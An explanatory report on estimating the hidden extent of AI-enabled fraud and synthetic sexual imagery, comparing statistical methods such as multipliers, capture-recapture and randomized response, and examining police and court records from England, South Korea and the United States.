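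Surveys pick up few cases of voice-clone fraud or synthetic imagery, but police counts are less useful for these harms than for homicide because they are not reported and recorded as consistently. The police inspectorate samples incidents from each force to check whether officers recorded the crimes they should have, but the Office for Statistics Regulation explains that these checks exclude fraud because only the City of London Police records it. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found* identified gaps in that force's own checks on Action Fraud data, which staff had to sort into 62 categories. An AI flag adds another judgement to a classification that was already hard to verify.

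These counts still have some uses despite the criticism. The best is tracking what happens to cases after they are reported, because the number of reports is the right denominator for that. Between January and June 2026, Report Fraud gave more than 180,000 victims an outcome, which for some was an explanation of why it had closed the case. If it published the outcomes of the 956 AI-related reports separately, readers could see how many reached a police force and how many ended with a suspect or a refund. The number of victims who didn't report would not affect these results, although the results would apply only to those who did.

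Complaints and police reports can also reveal methods that nobody thought to ask about. Some British victims believe that criminals used cloned voices to get past their bank's telephone security. A household survey could easily miss this kind of fraud because the victim never speaks to the offender. A few such reports give a bank enough reason to test its systems, whatever the true number of cases.

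Sudden jumps are also useful as evidence about reporting. South Korean police received 367 reports in the first 29 days of the crackdown, compared with about 54 expected at the earlier rate. Most of the additional 313 probably came from victims who would not have come forward without the crackdown, so the jump is better evidence of how many cases had been going unreported than of how quickly deepfakes were spreading.

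## Estimating the hidden total

The jump in South Korean reports does not show how many victims had still not come forward after the crackdown. To estimate a total that includes these victims, researchers have to combine a count of known cases with an assumption about the unknown ones. The simplest tool is a multiplier, the estimated number of offences for each recorded one, which is usually one divided by the reporting rate. If victims report a fifth of offences, the multiplier is five, and 200 reports imply 1,000 offences.

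### What 956 reports might imply

If victims report one fraud in eight, as the official estimate suggests, the 956 British reports that mention AI imply 956 × 8 = 7,648 cases. This figure covers only frauds in which the victim noticed the AI. If a quarter of victims notice it, the total is four times as large, or 30,592.

The general formula is:

cases = (flagged reports × share of flags that are correct) / (reporting rate × share of victims who recognise AI)

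Only the 956 is a count. The one-in-eight figure comes from fraud of all kinds, the one-quarter figure is invented, and the calculation treats every flag as correct. The table lists the assumptions and shows how the estimate of 30,592 would change if each one alone were wrong.

| Assumption | What would break it | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Every flagged report involved AI | Victims blame AI for ordinary scams; suppose half do | 15,296 |
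| One in eight is the rate for reports to Report Fraud | It also covers victims who told only their local police; direct reports are about 8% of estimated frauds | 47,800 |
| Victims of AI fraud report as often as other fraud victims | People report large losses more often; suppose 40% report | 9,560 |
| A quarter of victims recognise AI | Nobody has measured this; suppose a tenth do | 76,480 |
| Recognising AI doesn't affect reporting | Victims who learn that a video was fake may report because of it; suppose they report twice as often | 15,296 |
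| The reports and the reporting rate cover the same population | City of London Police figures include Northern Ireland and businesses, which the Crime Survey leaves out | Somewhat lower |

The assumption about large losses is the least likely to hold. Losses in the 956 reports totalled £9.6 million, an average of about £10,000, whereas most frauds that cause a loss cost the victim less than £250. A few very large losses may account for much of that average, but people who lose £10,000 probably report more often than one time in eight.

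The errors also compound. The 956 reports give an estimate of about 1,200 if half the flags are wrong, 40% of victims report and all of them recognise that AI was used. The same reports give about 120,000 if every flag is right, 8% of victims report and a tenth of them recognise that AI was used.

Researchers who only want to compare places can sometimes avoid multipliers. Buil-Gil and his colleagues at CREST note that taking the logarithm of crime rates often reduces the bias from incomplete recording, and in simulations sometimes removes it. The logarithm of recorded crime is the logarithm of true crime plus the logarithm of the recording rate, so a recording rate unrelated to the causes under study adds only noise. This probably wouldn't help with AI flags, because news coverage of deepfakes may affect both how often criminals use them and how often victims mention them.

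### How the Federal Trade Commission adjusts fraud losses

In *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025*, a report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) applies multipliers to reported dollar losses instead of case counts. People report these losses to Consumer Sentinel, a complaint database that also takes in reports from other agencies and companies.

Its reporting rates come from a 2020 study by Devesh Raval, who took the customers named in the records of nine FTC cases and looked for them in the complaint database. On average, 2.0% had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher. This is better evidence than asking victims whether they complained, because it doesn't depend on their memory. The FTC divides each group of reported losses for 2024 by its rate:

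- Losses under $1,000: $154 million / 0.020 = $7.7 billion
- Losses of $1,000 or more: $12.6 billion / 0.067 = about $188 billion

The total is $195.9 billion, about 15 times the $12.8 billion that people reported.

The estimate is weakest for very large losses. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, but losses of that size made up 93% of the money reported in 2024. The FTC therefore also calculated what it calls a very conservative estimate of $31.3 billion, which assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it.

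| Assumed reporting rate for losses of $10,000 or more | Estimated losses, 2024 |
|---|---|
| 6.7% | $196 billion |
| 13% | $110 billion |
| 25% | $67 billion |
| 50% | $43 billion |
| 100% | $31 billion |

*Banks see $68 billion in scam losses Washington misses* (Pape, 2026) puts the share of scams that reach federal agencies at 13%. That figure covers scams of every size, so it isn't clearly a better rate for the largest ones. The FTC also cites Anderson's finding that 4.8% of victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Applying that rate to all losses would give about $267 billion, but the median loss in the latest survey behind it was only $100.

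The latest estimate, which the FTC sent to Congress in October 2026, covers people aged 60 and over. They reported losing just over $3 billion in 2025, and the FTC puts their true losses between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) gives the lower figure as $13.5 billion. The previous year's range was $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. People of all ages reported losing about $16 billion in 2025. If the ratio of the upper estimate to reported losses were the same as in 2024, the upper estimate for all ages would be roughly $240 billion.

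The FTC used a smaller multiplier than the 40 that results from dividing $119.5 billion by $3 billion. For the 2024 estimate, it added complaints that came through the FBI and assumed that people who gave no age were as old, on average, as those who did. This raised older adults' share of reported losses from the $2.4 billion in the headline to about $5.4 billion.

A survey could test the upper estimate. According to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026), 6,769 older people reported losing $100,000 or more, and their losses made up 70% of the age group's total. At a reporting rate of 6.7%, about 100,000 older Americans would have lost that much in one year, or roughly one in 800. A survey of 8,000 people aged 60 and over should find about ten of them. If everyone reports such losses, it would probably find one or none.

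Using a fixed reporting rate also makes any improvement in reporting look like an increase in fraud. The FTC cites the economists Grosz and Raval, who found that a redesign of its reporting website substantially increased the number of reports. Dividing the newly reported losses by the old 6.7% rate would raise the estimate by about $15 for every extra dollar reported, even if fraudsters had taken no more money.

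These caveats are easy to leave out. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to a congressional committee, states that losses in 2024 "could be as high as $195.9 billion" but omits the $31.3 billion figure.

### A multiplier for AI-enabled fraud

The Consumer Federation of America has already applied a multiplier to AI fraud. Its *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates that losses to AI-enabled fraud were $6.3 billion in 2025. That figure matches the FBI's $893 million in AI-related losses multiplied by 7.1, the multiplier the group uses for all online crime.

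The multiplier of 7.1 implies that people report about 14% of losses. Using the FTC's 6.7% instead would raise the estimate from $6.3 billion to about $13 billion. Neither rate accounts for victims who didn't notice the AI, which would raise the estimate, or for the FBI's practice of labelling any complaint that mentions AI as AI-related, which would lower it. The press release describes the $6.3 billion as "another" loss on top of the $148 billion, but the FBI's overall total already includes AI-related losses, so adding the two figures would count those losses twice.

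### Capture–recapture, step by step

Capture–recapture estimates the hidden total from the overlap between incomplete lists, so it needs no reporting rate. Biologists have long used it to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and then count the marked fish in a second catch. For crime victims, two organisations' records replace the two catches.

Suppose the police have a list of 400 victims of voice-clone fraud and a helpline has a list of 600, with 60 people on both.

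1. Match the lists to find the 60 people who appear on both. Together the lists contain 400 + 600 − 60 = 940 different people.
2. Treat the helpline's list as a sample of all victims. The police know about 60 of its 600 people, or 10%.
3. Assume that the police also know about 10% of all other victims.
4. The police know about 400 people. If that is 10% of the total, there are 4,000 victims, and 3,060 of them are on neither list.

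The calculation is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 400 × 600 / 60 = 4,000

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people on the two lists, and m is the number on both. Because only 60 people are on both lists, the estimate has a 95% range of about 3,100 to 4,900 from chance alone.

The third step is the risky one. If the police refer victims to the helpline and the overlap doubles to 120 while the lists stay the same length, the estimate halves to 2,000, although the number of victims hasn't changed. If people call the helpline because they distrust the police, the overlap might fall to 30, which would double the estimate to 8,000. Poor matching also inflates the estimate, since an anonymous caller who went to the police too is counted as two people. Victims who could never appear on either list, such as women who don't know that a fake exists, are missing from the estimate.

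With three or more lists, analysts can estimate some of the dependence between organisations. But Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, show that every such method still needs an assumption about how the people on no list relate to those on at least one, and the lists can't be used to test it. Quetelet, who thought the dark figure could safely be ignored, promoted an early form of this method for counting populations but dropped it after de Keverberg raised a similar objection.

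### How the method fared with modern slavery

The best-known use of the method in criminology is an estimate of modern slavery in the United Kingdom. The Home Office announced in 2014 that there were between 10,000 and 13,000 potential victims in 2013. The statistician Bernard Silverman produced the estimate and published it with Kevin Bales and Olivia Hesketh the following year. They used six lists, which together contained 2,744 different people. The lists came from local authorities, charities and similar groups, police forces, government bodies, the National Crime Agency and the general public.

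Silverman's model predicts how many people appear on each combination of lists:

log(expected number) = μ + Σαᵢ + Σβᵢⱼ

Each αᵢ reflects the length of list i, and each βᵢⱼ reflects how much more or less lists i and j overlap than they would by chance. For people on no list, every α and β drops out, so the estimated dark figure is e^μ. Silverman added the β terms one at a time until another would not improve the fit enough. This gave an estimate of about 11,400 victims, three-quarters of them on no list.

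Applying the two-list formula to pairs from the same data shows why those β terms matter.

| Pair of lists | People on both | Two-list estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Local authorities (94) and charities (567) | 18 | 2,961 |
| Police forces (1,102) and charities (567) | 65 | 9,613 |
| Police forces (1,102) and government bodies (807) | 75 | 11,858 |
| Charities (567) and government bodies (807) | 25 | 18,303 |
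| Police forces (1,102) and general public (336) | 10 | 37,027 |

The smallest estimate is barely above the 2,744 people already known, perhaps because councils and charities refer cases to each other. The largest is probably due to poor matching. Silverman (2019) notes in *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* that reports from the public didn't always contain enough detail to match with other lists.

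Silverman's 2019 paper re-examines the original estimate. Combining or dropping lists and changing the rule for adding β terms gave totals between 10,700 and 14,200, which is reassuring. But a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers, and other standard ways of choosing a model might have selected one of them. All the existing methods were unstable on at least some real data, so Silverman developed a new one, which gave steadier results on the examples tested. By then, other researchers led by Whitehead had attacked the assumptions and accuracy of slavery estimates in general. Binette and Steorts describe the dispute as almost exactly repeating one that the statistician Richard Cormack began in 1999 over similar estimates in epidemiology.

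Nobody can check these estimates directly because the true number of victims is unknown. As a partial check, Binette and Steorts take a group whose size is known and see whether the method recovers it. Silverman's data allow a simple version of this test. Of the 1,102 people on the police list, 65 are also on the charities' list, 75 are on the government list and 5 are on both. The formula therefore estimates the size of the police list as 65 × 75 / 5 = 975, which is close. It gives 375 for the government list, which has 807 people, and 325 for the charities' list, which has 567. All three estimates are too low, as they would be if organisations refer cases to each other. But each depends on the same five people who appear on all three lists, so chance could explain much of the error.

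Small lists make this problem worse. Bales and colleagues also studied New Orleans, where eight organisations had recorded 185 victims, and 172 of them appeared on only one list. The estimate therefore depended on the 13 people who appeared on more than one. Lists of voice-clone victims would probably look more like those in New Orleans than those in the United Kingdom.

### Phishing sites, and the problem of what to count

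Online crime, unlike slavery, raises the question of what counts as one case. In *Fishing for phishes* (2007), Rhiannon Weaver and Collins used capture–recapture on two lists of reported phishing sites. Phishers hijack other people's machines and keep changing web addresses to get past filters, so a count of addresses partly measures how hard they try to avoid detection. The people compiling the lists may also notice some kinds of phishing more than others. Weaver and Collins therefore counted blocks of network addresses and grouped phishing attempts that behaved alike into scams.

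Synthetic images are also hard to match across lists, because people crop, compress and repost them. Two lists of files might hardly overlap even if the files show the same women. Matching the women's names would work better, but a platform that removes a fake often doesn't know who is in it.

No published capture–recapture estimate appears to exist for synthetic sexual imagery or AI-enabled fraud. One would be feasible for fraud because banks and the police both know victims' names. A trusted person could match the two lists without revealing the names, as often happens in slavery research. Banks and the police would both need to record whether the caller posed as a relative and which cases one had referred to the other.

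### Questions that hide the answer

Multipliers and capture–recapture start from reported cases. Researchers can also estimate the overall rate by surveying people who would lie if asked directly, such as offenders or embarrassed victims, with questions that hide each person's answer.

In a list experiment, researchers split respondents at random into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have sold something online", and says how many are true, but not which. The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have used an app to make a fake nude of somebody". The estimated share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true is the difference between the averages:

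p = average count with the sensitive item − average count without it

If the averages are 1.94 and 1.92, the estimate is 2%.

Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) tested the list experiment on a 2011 Mississippi referendum over an anti-abortion measure, where they could compare survey answers with the official result. Direct questions substantially understated the vote against the measure, and the list experiment came much closer. But most voters had opposed the measure, and rare behaviour is much harder to detect because random differences in the harmless answers can hide it. With four unrelated statements, each true of half the respondents, a list experiment with as many people as the ten-country survey (16,693) would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. It could not distinguish from zero the 1.8% of people in that survey who admitted to offending with deepfake pornography.

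Randomized response, which the economist Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, uses chance to protect each respondent. In one version, people roll a die in private. They say "yes" if it shows one, "no" if it shows six, and answer truthfully otherwise. A "yes" may just mean that somebody rolled a one. Since a sixth of people say "yes" because of the die and two-thirds answer truthfully:

observed = 1/6 + (2/3) × p, so p = (observed − 1/6) × 3/2

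Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues (2005) reviewed studies in which researchers already knew the true answer for each respondent. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomized response, slightly fewer than the 42% in face-to-face interviews.

If 1.8% of people had offended, 17.9% should say "yes", and the estimate from a survey of 16,693 people would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points. But some people say "no" whatever the die shows, to avoid appearing guilty. If 5% of respondents did that, the estimate would fall to 0.5%, and at 7% it would be below zero. Estimates can also be too high. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) found that the crosswise model, a popular variant, made a considerable number of innocent people look guilty.

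### Asking people about victims they know

The network scale-up method asks respondents how many victims they know, then compares that with how many people they know in total:

hidden total = population × (victims known to respondents / people known to respondents)

Few people can say how many acquaintances they have, so researchers ask how many people they know in groups of known size. If one person in 150 were a nurse and respondents knew two nurses on average, they would know about 300 people each.

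This method suits rare crimes because a small survey covers many people. If one adult in 5,300 has lost money to a family impostor, as in the 2017 American survey, asking 2,000 adults directly would probably find no victims. But if each respondent knows 300 people, they know about 600,000 between them, including about 113 victims, though more than one respondent may know the same victim.

Respondents can count only the victims they have heard about. Most American fraud victims told family or friends, but few would tell 300 acquaintances. If each acquaintance had a 10% chance of knowing, respondents would mention about 11 victims, and the estimate would be a tenth of the true figure. Researchers can ask known victims how many of their acquaintances know, and use the answers to correct the estimate.

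In 1998 Killworth, McCarty and colleagues used the network scale-up method to estimate that about 800,000 Americans had HIV, in line with official estimates at the time. But when Salganik and colleagues (2011) used it to estimate the number of heavy drug users in Curitiba, Brazil, their estimates were five to ten times higher than those from standard methods, and they could not tell which were right. In an experiment in Rwanda, Feehan and colleagues (2016) found that asking people about a smaller circle of closer contacts produced more accurate estimates, although it collected less information.

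### Which method suits which harm

The table ranks the five methods for each harm, with 1 as the best fit.

| Method | Voice-clone fraud | Synthetic sexual imagery |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1 | 4 |
| Capture–recapture | 2 | 3 |
| Network scale-up | 3 | 1 |
| Randomized response | 4 | 2 |
| List experiment | 5 | 5 |

Multipliers are the first choice for voice-clone fraud because investigators could measure the reporting rate properly. When police close down a fraud ring, its bank accounts show who paid, and investigators can look for those people in the complaint records, as Raval did. They should measure the rate separately for large and small losses, because the FTC's range is so wide mainly because nobody has measured it for large ones. Capture–recapture with bank and police records would be a good check, but cases that banks referred to the police would have to be removed first. Network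 scale-up would find more victims than a direct survey, but a friend's secondhand account is poor evidence that a voice was cloned. Fraud victims have less to hide than offenders do, so randomized response and list experiments would add a lot of noise without making answers much more honest.

The methods rank differently for synthetic imagery because many victims don't know the images exist. No reporting rate covers these victims, and they can't appear on a police or helpline list. Classmates or colleagues may have seen a fake that its subject has not, so network scale-up can reach some of these victims. It will work less well in South Korea, where respondents who say they have seen an image may be admitting to a crime. When an offender keeps the images on his own computer, only he can report them, so randomized response ranks above capture–recapture. But the yes-or-no question in randomized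 response can't show how many people each offender targeted.

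## Police and court records

Criminologists study what happens after a victim goes to the police, which estimates of the hidden total do not show. They take a cohort, meaning every offence that police recorded in a given period, trace each one to its outcome, and note the reason if it closed without a charge.

A quicker method is to divide the charges in a year by the offences police recorded that year. This gives the wrong rate when the number of offences is changing, because many of the charges are for offences from the year before. Suppose police charge a suspect in 10% of cases, always a year after recording them, and recorded offences double from 500 one year to 1,000 the next. The quicker method gives 50 charges for 1,000 offences, or 5%, half the true rate.

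The reason for closing a case matters as much as the charge rate. Police forces in England and Wales give each closed case a numbered outcome code:

- Code 1: police have charged or summonsed a suspect.
- Code 14: there is no suspect, and the victim does not support further action.
- Code 15: there is a suspect and the victim supports action, but the evidence is too weak.
- Code 16: there is a suspect, but the victim does not support further action.
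- Code 18: police have finished investigating without finding a suspect.
- Code 21: police have decided that further investigation is not in the public interest.

Better forensic work might help with code 18 but would do little for code 16.

### Intimate-image offences in one English force

West Midlands Police, the force for Birmingham and the surrounding area, has released outcomes for intimate-image offences in response to an information request. The figures cover sharing intimate images and threatening to share them, but do not separate synthetic images from real ones. They are grouped into years running from July to June, with the last year ending early, at the end of February 2026.

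| | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 (8 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 823 | 648 | 904 | 709 |
| Charged or summonsed (code 1) | 20 | 16 | 20 | 10 |
| Suspect, but victim does not support action (16) | 433 | 317 | 402 | 199 |
| Suspect and willing victim, but weak evidence (15) | 179 | 125 | 192 | 133 |
| No suspect (14 and 18) | 164 | 161 | 233 | 227 |
| Other outcomes | 26 | 29 | 47 | 35 |
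| Still open | 1 | 0 | 10 | 105 |

In each of the three complete years, between 2.2% and 2.5% of recorded offences led to a charge. The rate for the latest year is 1.4%, but it will probably rise because 15% of the cases are still open.

Police had a suspect in about 650 of the 904 cases from 2024/25, or 72%, and charged only 3% of those. In the invented example of 10,000 offences, by contrast, police found a suspect in a quarter of recorded cases, and 40% of those led to a charge. Victims of image abuse can often name the offender, since almost half of offenders in the ten-country survey were current or former partners.

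The closure codes give a rough idea of what would raise the charge rate. Among the 2024/25 cases with a suspect and no sign that the victim opposed action, police charged about 8%. If police had charged the 402 cases without the victim's support at the same rate, there would have been about 34 more charges, and the overall rate would have been 6%. Finding a suspect in all 233 cases that lacked one would have added only about seven charges at the current rate. Victim support therefore seems to matter more than identification for this offence, although weak evidence would still stop most cases. The calculation assumes that cases without the victim's support are as strong as the others, which may not be true.

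Code 16 does not record why the victim did not support action. Some victims only want the image taken down, which the police may already have helped to arrange, so these cases may not be failures of enforcement. Others give up after months without news, and those cases clearly are. Forces could separate the two by recording when and why each victim withdrew.

Police can also act against an offender without bringing a charge. In 2024/25 the force issued nine cautions and settled 16 cases by community resolution, an informal agreement such as an apology. Counting these along with charges, 5% of recorded offences led to some action against the offender. The force used the public-interest code in only seven cases.

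Halfway through the second year, the new basic offence of sharing an image without consent removed the need to prove that the offender intended to cause distress. The overall charge rate did not rise, but in the latest year the basic offence accounted for six of the ten charges and only 86 of the 709 records. Dropping the intent requirement may have made cases easier to charge, or officers may have relabelled records to match the charge that prosecutors chose. Six cases are too few to tell, and one force may not be typical of the country.

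### South Korea's high clearance rate

South Korean police publish separate figures for sexual deepfakes, and these look much better. Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) reports 1,827 deepfake offences between November 2024 and October 2025. Police cleared 1,462 of them (80%) and arrested 1,438 people. Across all online sexual offences in the same period, they arrested 3,557 people and detained 221 (6%).

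An "arrest" in these figures usually means that police have identified a suspect and opened a case against them. In July 2026, for example, police in South Chungcheong province sent a high-school student's case to prosecutors over deepfakes of three classmates. The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content* reports that they never detained the student. The 80% figure is therefore more comparable to the 72% of West Midlands cases with a suspect than to the 2% with a charge, though South Korean police probably need more evidence to count a case as cleared than an English force needs to name a suspect.

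Other reports of the same crackdown give 1,553 deepfake cases. Financial News says this figure covers only "false video" offences under the statute on sexual crimes. The larger figure also includes child sexual exploitation material that offenders made or edited with deepfake tools, which must account for the other 274 cases. The Korea Herald, however, reports that police counted deepfakes of minors in both categories. That is hard to reconcile with the published figures, because the four categories of online sexual offence add up to exactly the total of 4,413 cases.

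Police can have a high clearance rate among known cases and still miss most offenders. If victims reported one deepfake in ten (an invented figure), police would have a suspect for only 8% of all offences. The reported cases are also likely to be easier to solve. About 62% of the deepfake suspects were teenagers, according to The Korea Herald. When fakes of several girls from one class appear in a school chat group, the victims may have a good idea who made them, but a woman whose picture a stranger took from Instagram has no such lead.

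Some cases also already have a suspect when they enter the records. When a victim reports a fake, police may never find out who made it, but an undercover officer in a chat room starts with possible suspects. If police clear 70% of 1,000 victim reports and then add 300 undercover cases, all cleared, the clearance rate rises to 77%, although police have solved no more of the victims' reports.

Undercover policing has grown quickly. 장 (2026), in *성착취물 유포·시청 등 1506명 검거…위장수사 246% 늘었다*, explains that a June 2025 law change let police go undercover in cases with adult victims as well as children. In the Herald Business newspaper, 김 (2026), *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*, reports that police ran 879 undercover investigations into online sexual offences between 17 November 2025 and 31 October 2026 and arrested 877 people through them.

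In another investigation, police arrested a man who had sold deepfakes made from photographs that customers sent him, and then arrested 112 of the customers. Police might never have found these customers through victims' reports, since a buyer can keep the video to himself.

In September 2026 police in Seoul arrested one of their own officers. Jung (2026), in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*, reports that he allegedly made more than 400 explicit deepfakes of people he knew, over more than two years. An undercover investigation of a Telegram chat room led to him. Until then, any of his alleged offences that nobody had reported were missing from both the recorded crimes and the solved crimes used to calculate the clearance rate.

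### A fall in recorded deepfakes

Police recorded 4,411 online sexual offence cases of all kinds in the latest crackdown, almost the same number as in the previous one. They cleared 3,267 cases, arrested 3,430 people and detained 148. The clearance rate fell from 77% to 74%. If police cleared nearly all the undercover cases, the rate for cases reported by victims probably fell by more.

Recorded deepfake offences dropped by about a quarter. 김 gives 1,168 for the whole crackdown and 1,176 for January to October 2026, compared with 1,603 in the same months of 2025. The two 2026 figures cannot measure the same thing, because the crackdown lasted longer and included those ten months, yet its count is lower. The 1,168 probably uses the narrow legal category, like the previous year's 1,553, and the 1,176 the broad one. The fall is about 25% on the narrow measure and 27% on the broad one.

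Police attribute the fall in reports to tougher punishment and a coordinated government response. They may be right, but reports had surged after the August 2024 crackdown, and some of the fall may be the end of that surge. By contrast, the country's media regulator had more than 17,000 deepfake sex videos up for review by August 2026, already more than in all of 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026).

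Both trends could be real, because one offender can make thousands of videos. The Seoul officer possessed about 2,600 deepfakes. The regulator's workload also depends on how many videos other agencies send it. 장 reports that police requests for deletion or blocking and referrals of victims to support services rose by 49% in the first six months of the latest crackdown. Police could settle the question by publishing the number of people depicted as well as the number of cases.

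### When the evidence is abroad

Investigators often need a platform's records to link an account to a person. South Korean police sent 26,697 requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and received about 15,466 responses, or 58%, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*. A response may not identify anyone, so the share of useful answers is probably lower. Police can still clear a case if one of several requests succeeds, or if the victim already suspects a classmate.

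South Korea has not joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty that helps countries share evidence of cybercrime, although the Council of Europe invited it to in 2023. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, wants it to join and to set up "Korean desks" in the countries where the large platforms are based.

### How generative AI changes an investigation

AI may also make offenders harder to identify by removing clues from the image itself. *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) compares how police would investigate image-based abuse with and without AI. It distinguishes clues that narrow down the suspects from clues that test whether a particular suspect did it.

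In one scenario, a man secretly films himself having sex with his girlfriend and uploads the video after they separate. She knows at once who made it. The flat is in the background, his tattoos may be visible, and the file may contain data about the camera. If he instead makes a fake from her public photographs, the maker could be anyone with an internet connection, and police have only the uploader's account and the time of the upload to work from.

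Sextortion, in which an offender threatens to publish intimate images unless the victim pays, changes in a similar way. An offender without AI usually has to win the victim's trust first, often on a dating site and then on a messaging app. The offender may make a mistake in any of these conversations, and each platform may hold different details about them. With AI, the offender can skip this stage and start with the threat. Wyss and colleagues expect the payment stage to stay the same, so tracing payments should work as well as before.

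AI also creates new evidence, such as nudification apps on a phone, the original photographs, payment records and the requests that a user typed. But police can usually get this evidence only after they have a suspect whose devices they can search. Wyss and colleagues conclude that AI helps offenders overall, but they argue from four constructed scenarios and have no data on real investigations.

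The West Midlands figures are a weak test of whether AI is making offenders harder to find. The share of cases without a suspect rose from 20% in 2022/23 to 25% and 26% in the next two years and at least 32% in 2025/26, as expected if AI were having this effect. But sextortion by overseas gangs would also raise that share without any AI. The share of male victims (among those whose sex is known) rose from 21% to 29% over the same period, which fits the sextortion explanation because such gangs often target men. Separating the two explanations would require a flag for synthetic images.

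### Cases under the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Beck, a reporter for the newsletter Court Watch, reviewed the federal cases under the TAKE IT DOWN Act in July 2026 and found three defendants. The act's criminal provisions had been in effect for 14 months.

The first was James Strahler, the Ohio man now serving 15 years. A woman he had dated went to her local police after almost two weeks of threatening messages, some with fake sexual images of her. Meanwhile, Strahler was texting her as a sympathetic friend. Police questioned him two days later, and he admitted sending the messages. He faced only local misdemeanour charges and an order to stay away from her. He started again in April 2025, and a search of his phone revealed two more victims. The police handed the case to the FBI that June after more women came forward.

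He pleaded guilty in April 2026, and the U.S. Department of Justice announced the plea the same day. Beck dates the plea to 14 July, which is probably a mistake. He admitted cyberstalking, publishing digital forgeries, and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. The forgery charge carries at most two years when the victims are adults, so at least 13 of his 15 years in prison came from the other charges. Statistics that list each defendant only under the most serious offence would not count this as a deepfake case.

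In May 2026, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two men with publishing AI deepfake pornography. Both are presumed innocent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that Cornelius Shannon, 51, published at least 360 albums of deepfakes depicting about 90 women, and that Arturo Hernandez, 20, published about 113 albums depicting about 50 women, including some who are not public figures. According to Beck, the FBI linked Shannon to his account by comparing his driving records with the account's profile picture. Someone who used no picture of himself would have been harder to find.

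The following month, US authorities seized two websites, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which carried hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images and videos of famous women. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes this as the first domain seizure under the Act. Italian police had alerted US authorities, who gathered evidence and shared it with France through the Budapest Convention. French police then arrested a man in Nice on French charges.

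The seizure may have affected more victims than all three prosecutions, but it would not appear in a count of American convictions. It also required a judge to find only probable cause that the sites were being used for crimes under the Act, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Beck concludes that the law has so far worked best against the most prolific offenders, and doubts that it will work as well against a classmate or former boyfriend who makes a few images. Three cases are not many to judge by, but the reasoning is sound, because large public collections attract attention and leave more evidence.

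### A fair rate for a new law

Three defendants in 14 months is a small number for a large country, but new criminal laws usually produce few cases at first. They apply only to acts committed after they take effect, so the TAKE IT DOWN Act did not cover fakes that Strahler published before 19 May 2025. Investigators also need time to gather evidence, and courts need time to reach a verdict. The Brooklyn arrests came a year after the Act took effect, and Strahler's sentence came almost 16 months after.

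Delays in charging can make a new law's charge rate look lower than it is. Suppose police receive 100 reports a month, 5% of reports lead to a charge, and each charge takes nine months. By the end of the first year, police have received 1,200 reports but charged only 15 people, because only the 300 reports from the first three months are old enough to have produced charges.

- Charges divided by all reports: 15 / 1,200 = 1.25%
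- Charges divided by reports at least nine months old: 15 / 300 = 5%

In the second year there will be 60 charges for another 1,200 reports. The first method would suggest enforcement had improved fourfold, although nothing had changed. A fair rate gives every case the same time to develop. When cases vary widely in length, analysts can use survival analysis, a set of methods from medicine that count each open case for as long as it has been observed.

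The numerator and denominator must also count the same kind of cases. In the three-country survey of offending, 2.6% of Americans admitted offences with AI-generated sexual images, equivalent to about 7 million adults. Dividing three defendants by 7 million would be misleading, because the survey covers respondents' entire adult lives, mostly before the Act, and includes people who made images without publishing them. Federal cases are also only some of the prosecutions, because almost every state had passed at least one deepfake law before Congress acted.

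The result also depends on whether one counts offenders or victims. The three defendants had about 146 victims in total, if the Brooklyn allegations are true and Strahler's only victims were the six women. A count of victims whose alleged offender faces a charge would therefore be almost 50 times as large as a count of defendants.

English figures on the new offence of creating a synthetic intimate image will need the same care. West Midlands Police found no records of the offence up to the end of February 2026, but it had been in force for only 23 days. A woman who discovered in March 2026 that a colleague had made a fake intimate image of her in 2025 could not use the new law.

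### Why court records do not reveal voice clones

No published count of prosecutions for voice-clone fraud appears to exist. Court records list cases by the law the defendant broke, which is the same with or without a cloned voice.

A Florida case shows how the use of a voice clone can go uncounted in crime statistics. David Sanchez impersonated the popular online streamer N3ON and persuaded the organisers of a cryptocurrency project that N3ON would promote it. He set up fake accounts, signed agreements in the streamer's name, and sent an AI-generated recording of the streamer's voice to confirm the deal. The victims transferred about $260,000 in cryptocurrency. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026), he pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft. Neither offence is labelled as fraud or as involving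 AI, so a researcher who searched a database for fraud convictions would miss the case.

Sanchez sent a recording, which the victims could keep and investigators could examine. The calls to parents that most people associate with voice cloning are live, and a live call usually leaves only a phone number, which the caller can fake. Convictions may therefore over-represent frauds that leave a recording of the cloned voice. Prosecutors may also leave AI out of a case even when they suspect it was used, because they do not have to prove it.

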